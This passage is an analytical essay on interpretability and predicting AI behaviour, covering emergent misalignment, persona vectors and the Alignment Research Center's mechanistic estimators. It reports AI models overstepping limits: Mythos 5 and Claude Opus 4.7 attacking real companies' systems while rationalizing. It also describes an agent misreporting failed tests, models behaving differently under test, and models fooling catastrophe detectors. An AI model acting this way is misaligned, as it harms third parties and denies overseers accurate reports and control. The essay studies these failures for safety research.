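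Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own, but "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. This seems about right, because the difference in the first measure is small, the second figure has no matched control, and the autoencoder can produce false details. But the results from both tools agree with the behavioural evidence, which makes a shared explanation more likely.

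The investigators also looked for signs that the model was making excuses. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalization in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 insisted that its actions were harmless. Anthropic notes that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

A second, unreleased model came closer to providing a control. It often wrote that it would not proceed against a real target and then carried on with its task, and 10 of 210 such answers showed stable signs of rationalization. Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But if these were the 15 remaining answers to the same question, the same rate would produce fewer than one answer with such signs, so finding none is only weak evidence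 that the two groups differ.

Every intervention in this investigation changed the transcript rather than the activations, so the internal readings can at best show what the model represented. They cannot show why it continued, or that a hidden doubt affected what it did. The readings also depend on the higher-level concepts, because the investigators looked for words expressing doubt and for descriptions of rationalization after the model's behaviour had made them suspicious.

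In edited transcripts, a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. This suggests that the model continued partly because it had already started. Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in a separate incident, responded more to being denied permission than to evidence that the company was real. It attacked or explored the company's system in about 69% of unedited runs and 67% of runs with added evidence that the company was real. A notice forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator stopped it.

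Training may also explain part of the trait. Before training the final version of Mythos 5, Anthropic removed some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic did not find a definite root cause, but the comparison gives a developer something to change without an analysis of circuits.

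### A lever or an explanation

A direction in a model's activations can control a trait without explaining it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) suggests using persona vectors more to map what a model's training has encouraged or resisted than to adjust the model. It leaves open whether such a map applies to other models or remains accurate after fine-tuning.

The persona account of emergent misalignment explains why training on one kind of bad advice has such broad effects. It explains much less about how the later layers turn an active toxic persona feature into a suggestion to rob a bank. Wang and colleagues say that explaining this step may require studying circuits. Haseeb and Tahir have identified some of the heads that feed into the direction, but replacing them still left between 11% and 23% of answers misaligned.

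*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival account, attributing the behaviour to damage to the model's ability to keep different characters distinct and stable. Steering alone cannot distinguish between the two accounts, because pushing a model towards a villain should produce villainous answers under both. As a better test, the paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve its imitations of other characters. If the assistant still became malicious, the collapse could not fully explain the behaviour.

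A reductionist can point out that in emergent misalignment, the persona directions exist before the bad training, their activation rises during it, and changing them can produce or suppress the trait. The directions also help explain a pattern that nobody would have predicted from the training data alone. Where a feature doesn't match what people call "misalignment", the reductionist can say that the word covers several different things, as "jade" covers both jadeite and nephrite.

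An anti-reductionist will reply that the explanation is still about characters. Researchers learned what the toxic persona direction represents by reading stories and insults, and "the model is playing a villain" would explain the bank robbery just as well if the network represented the villain elsewhere. On this view, the direction only shows where to intervene in the network. This resembles Fodor's view that a higher-level explanation can stand on its own while lower-level science describes the mechanism.

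The anti-reductionist is right about where the explanatory vocabulary comes from, but studying models' internals has produced findings about mechanism that describing them as characters did not. Researchers distinguished the features that drive misalignment from those that protect against it, and found that one provocative feature can cause two very different faults. These findings still fall well short of a derivation. Anthropic's investigation favours the anti-reductionist, because editing transcripts revealed more about what the model's actions depended on than examining its activations did.

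Finding a direction that changes how often the coding agent reports failed tests would begin to explain its honesty. A researcher would also have to show what sets the strength of that direction in ordinary sessions, which later components use it, and how they turn it into the words of the report.

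## Predicting behaviour that testing has not shown

Even without knowing how the coding agent's honesty works, its developer can test it many times. Suppose the agent misreports a failed test with probability *p*, independently on each trial. The chance of seeing no misreports in *n* trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can be 95% confident that *p* is below the value that makes this chance 5%:

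(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After a million clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is three in a million. If people then use the agent a billion times, the test results are still compatible with 3,000 misreports.

The bound also assumes that the tests contain the same mix of situations as real use. Suppose the agent always misreports in one unusual situation, which occurs in one in ten million tests. A million tests have a 90% chance of missing it. If the same situation occurs in one in ten thousand real sessions, the agent will misreport 100,000 times in a billion sessions. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them is an extreme case of this mismatch, and no number of tests of the same kind would expose it.

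### Proving a bound from the weights

A proof based on a network's weights could cover every case, not just those tested. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues wrote computer-assisted proofs about the accuracy of 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head. The transformers read four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the network on all of them, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the mechanism.

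The researchers shortened the proof by using what they had learned about the network. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the network then copies the number with the most weight to its output. Because the head takes a weighted average, a mixture of distracting numbers can do no more harm than the worst of them repeated. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (which affects how the head distributes its attention) and one repeated distracting number. There are at most a few hundred thousand of these inputs, and the number of checks avoided grows rapidly with the length of the input.

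Still shorter proofs replaced parts of the network with simple approximations, such as "attention rises with the size of the number", and bounded the resulting error. These proofs took less computation but guaranteed a lower accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful account of the mechanism led to a tighter bound on accuracy. A proof's length and the tightness of its bound therefore together measure how good an explanation is.

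The main obstacle was the part of the network that the explanation treated as noise. Suppose an approximation leaves out 100 small effects, each of size 1 and equally likely to push the output up or down. Their total will typically be about 10 in either direction. But a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a total of 100, and such allowances compound with each step of the calculation.

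Later in 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks that combine the elements of a mathematical group, the task on which Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had tested recurrence. They could not get a useful bound from the explanations already published. With a more complete explanation of their own, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and checking it was three times faster than trying every input. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues extended the approach to an MLP layer in a network that does modular addition, the arithmetic of hours on a clock. All of these networks are tiny, and their tasks have exact answers.

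### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, gives up proof to avoid compounding allowances. It is developing *mechanistic estimators*, which treat leftover effects as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. For the 100 small effects, such an estimator would predict a total of zero, give or take about 10.

The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Mike Winer, one of its researchers, describes it in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) as a ban on assuming that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. His example is the share of whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. The true share is very close to half. If we factored 1,000 of these numbers and found that 520 had an even number of prime factors, sampling would put the share at 52%. A mechanistic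 estimator starts from an argument that the share should be about half and that the result for one number carries no information about the others. It therefore applies the 1,000 results only to the numbers that were factored, which moves its estimate from 50% to about 50.000002%.

By this standard, we can infer almost nothing about the coding agent's next billion reports from a million honest ones unless someone can explain why the agent was honest. The standard seems needlessly strict for an ordinary program, but it makes more sense for a model that might behave well only when it is being tested, because good behaviour in tests would not show how it behaves otherwise.

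A structural explanation can also give access to events that are too rare to sample. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) imagines a detector that classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each condition holds in one case in a million and the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million runs, while waiting to observe a catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸. But the probability of a catastrophe depends heavily on whether the conditions are independent. If two of them always occur together, it is 10⁻¹², a million times higher. A coding agent's motive for concealing a failure might well tend to arise in the same projects where nobody checks its work. Someone would therefore have to show, from the structure of the network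 and its inputs, that the conditions are independent.

### The Matching Sampling Principle

The Center conjectures that mechanistic estimators can always do at least as well as sampling. Its *Matching Sampling Principle* concerns a system with weights θ whose output, M(c, x), depends on a context *c* and an input *x*. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, its average over *x* is the probability of a catastrophe in context *c*.

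The principle states that for every architecture there is an estimator, G, and that for every setting of the weights there is an explanation, π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ. For every tolerance ε above zero, they must satisfy three conditions:

1. G takes no more than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the system 1/ε² times.
2. On average over contexts, the squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance of the output:

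   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

3. G is mechanistic.

E_c and E_x are averages over randomly chosen contexts and inputs. The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from taking 1/ε² random samples. If ε is 0.01, G gets roughly the time needed for 10,000 runs and has to be at least as accurate as an average over 10,000 samples. The context prevents the explanation from simply stating the answer, because a single explanation has to work for a context chosen at random from many and is too short to list the answers to all of them.

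An explanation would not help a developer if nobody could find it. The Center therefore has another version of the principle, in which a procedure builds the explanation while the network trains and takes no more than a fixed multiple of the training time. If finding the explanation took as long as training the network, the total time would double, which the Center considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

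Matching sampling is a low standard for very rare events, though. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a combination lock. Someone who guesses that a random combination never opens the lock is almost exactly right without having learned anything about it. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion. Estimating that probability from 1,000 samples gives an expected squared error of about 10⁻¹², while guessing "never" gives 10⁻¹⁸. The guess is a million times better by this measure, but it does not help a developer tell whether the risk is one in a billion or one in a trillion. The Center expects an estimator that can match sampling on every network to do far better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit, but the principle itself does not guarantee this.

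### From training to a probability of catastrophe

Winer sets out how the Center hopes to use these estimators:

1. Monitor a model's training and detect structure as training adds it to the weights.
2. Turn that structure into an explanation that improves the estimator.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the model will meet, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
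4. Train the model further to reduce the estimate.

This route would not require anyone to have seen the model fail, but most of it does not exist yet. Winer says the Center does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of detecting structure and using it in an estimator, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". The Center has spent very little time on realistic inputs, such as the requests people send to a chatbot, or on defining which behaviour to aim for. It would also like to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but Winer cannot say how that would work and doubts that any of his colleagues can.

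In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at the Center until January 2025, questions whether everything a network does has an explanation. His example is a model that predicts "Obama" after "Barack", where there is nothing to explain beyond the fact that people write the two words together. But if an explanation may take some regularities as given, it might also take as given that the model behaves well whenever anyone asks it to, and could then miss deception.

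Paul Christiano, who founded the Center, replied in 2026 that its researchers now take only facts about the input data as given and want to explain everything the network computes. They also prefer simple facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack", to claims like "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the task much bigger, because the explanation has to cover all the structure the network has learned.

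### What the estimators can do so far

The Center has made the most progress on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) considers MLPs whose inputs follow a bell curve. Its method carries a summary of the activations from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. Suppose a neuron's input follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The neuron applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. If a neuron in the next layer combines two such outputs with weights of 1 and −0.5, its average input is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20.

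The summary consists of *cumulants*. The simplest are the means, variances and covariances of the activations, and the higher-order ones measure how the activations' distribution differs from a bell curve. Tracking higher orders takes more computation and, in wide enough networks, gives a more accurate answer.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a fairly small target error. In experiments on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four, for the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

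The method was particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. In one test with four layers, it used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Sampling with that much computation is less accurate than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. The method's relative error was under 30% even for events a hundred times rarer (about one in 570,000).

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited the public to improve on the Center's methods, which it said "break down as the depth grows". The contest's first phase used networks with 32 layers. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that improved forms of sampling beat methods that relied only on cumulants. The gain from the Center's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. One difficulty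 is that neurons close to their thresholds tend to switch on together, which a summary that treats each neuron separately cannot represent. The leading entrants, whose errors were roughly a hundred times smaller than those of the best published entries, did not reveal their methods, so a mechanistic method may still have won. The second phase uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

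In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, the Alignment Research Center also reports that its methods roughly match or beat sampling at estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has. They do less well at estimating the permanent of a random table of numbers, which is a sum of products of its entries.

Random networks are the easy case because they have no learned structure to explain. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, while a language model can have a billion times as many. The Center does not think the field is close to fully understanding the networks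 in this collection.

In earlier work on small language models, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated the probability of rare outputs. Their most accurate method was importance sampling, which looks for inputs that make the rare output more likely, samples them more often and then corrects for the oversampling. Methods that extrapolated from the activations were less accurate, though Hilton notes in his talk *Low probability estimation* that they still beat ordinary sampling. A model's internals may therefore be most useful for deciding which tests to run.

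In *Returning to ARC* (2026), which he wrote on becoming the Center's executive director again, Christiano says that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a given type of maths problem but cannot predict that rate by analysing the model's mechanism. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that finding the explanation is only modestly harder than training the network below 50%. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

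### Whether anything is quicker than running the agent

The only way to find out what some complex systems will do may be to run them. In 1997, the philosopher Mark Bedau called a property of a system *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from the system's parts and their rules, but only by simulation. A standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. One pattern of five cells, the R-pentomino, takes 1,103 steps to settle down, and the obvious way to learn this is to run them all. Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if there is no faster way to find its outcome than to run it.

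Weak emergence is compatible with reduction in Butterfield's sense, because a simulation is a derivation from the parts. But if a network's behaviour were weakly emergent, no one could use that derivation to predict it.

Some critics of interpretability argue that an AI agent and its environment form a complex system, much like an organism in an ecosystem, so the most efficient way to predict what the agent will do is to run it in that exact environment. If so, studying its weights would give no advance warning. The argument assumes that agents resemble ecosystems in this respect, which is plausible but unproved. Complexity theorists have proved, without relying on any open conjecture, that some computations cannot be sped up much. But their proof uses problems constructed for the purpose, and it does not show that predicting a trained network also lacks a shortcut.

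Whether there is a shortcut also depends on the question. The glider, another five-cell pattern in the Game of Life, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. We can therefore calculate, without simulating the steps, that it will have moved 250,000 cells after a million steps on an otherwise empty grid.

Prime factors provide a closer comparison with the agent. As far as mathematicians know, the only general way to tell whether a large number has an even number of prime factors is, in effect, to factor it. Yet they can prove that the share of numbers with an even number of prime factors approaches half. A proportion can therefore be estimated without calculating each case, even if no individual case can be settled any other way. The Matching Sampling Principle also allows an estimator as much time as many runs of the network would take, so the estimator does not need a shortcut for any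 single run. Even if the coding agent's sessions are irreducible, that would not rule out a good estimate of how often it misreports a failure.

This reply works better for common behaviour than for rare failures. Ecologists can roughly predict the mix of species in a forest, but not which tree will fill a particular gap. A failure that depends on an exact sequence of events over a long session may be similarly hard to predict. Other agents add to the difficulty because their actions are part of the sequence. A bound based on separated scales could rule out such failures without simulating them, but current tools do not provide one.

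### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a useful explanation exists, finding it might take too long. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether an MLP contains a circuit, no larger than a given size, that produces the same output as the whole network on one particular input. NP-complete problems are among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Finding a circuit that works on every input is harder still. Many versions of the problem remain hard when an approximate answer would do, or when features such as the network's depth are small.

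These results depend on unproved assumptions. NP-completeness rules out an efficient method only if P ≠ NP, that is, if some problems whose solutions are easy to check can't be solved efficiently. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but no one has proved it.

Even if P ≠ NP, the search need not take exponential time. Arguments that it must usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Those arguments no longer hold, but the search could still take far too long to be practical.

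The results about networks with small depth or similar limits depend on a different conjecture, that the problem classes FPT and W[1] differ. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not settle this conjecture, but it removes one argument for it, because the hypothesis would have implied it.

These are all worst-case results. If the assumptions hold, no efficient method works for every possible network, but training may produce networks that are much easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues also found an efficient method for the more modest task of finding a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one component it cannot do without, though the circuit may not be the smallest. A circuit somewhat larger than necessary could still be good enough for predicting what the coding agent will do.

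Deliberate concealment is a more troubling worst case. Winer points out that most cryptographers believe programs can be scrambled by *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which, as he describes it, prevents any efficient observer from learning more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone could scramble a model's weights this way, studying them would add nothing to testing. The Center proposes watching the structure form during training, before anything can hide it. This might work for the developer, but not for an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights.

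### Prediction without understanding

If the Center's programme succeeds, people may be unable to follow its explanations. *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use it to estimate a probability, such as a one-in-ten-million chance that the coding agent leaves a failed test out of its report. The estimate would come from the agent's internals, but nobody could give the reasons for it in ordinary language.

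So people need not understand an account for it to predict behaviour. What it predicts would still depend on a definition that people supply. In the Center's scheme, that definition is a catastrophe detector, perhaps built from several AI models working together. The Center recognises that a model cleverer than the detector could fool it, in which case the estimate would describe only the detected failures. Separating lies from mistakes among the undetected failures would still require the bridge-law conditions φ and χ.

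People would also need a reason to trust the number. A computer can check a compact proof, so people can rely on it without understanding it. The Center does not require its explanations to be checkable this way, and instead aims for estimates that are accurate on average over the randomness of training.

A developer could test such an estimator on rare but harmless outputs. If it gave each of 1,000 outputs a probability of one in a million, they should appear about 1,000 times in total over a million runs. Accurate estimates for many such outputs would be a reason to trust its estimates for harmful ones, but a weaker reason if the harmful behaviour came from a mechanism that played no part in the harmless outputs.
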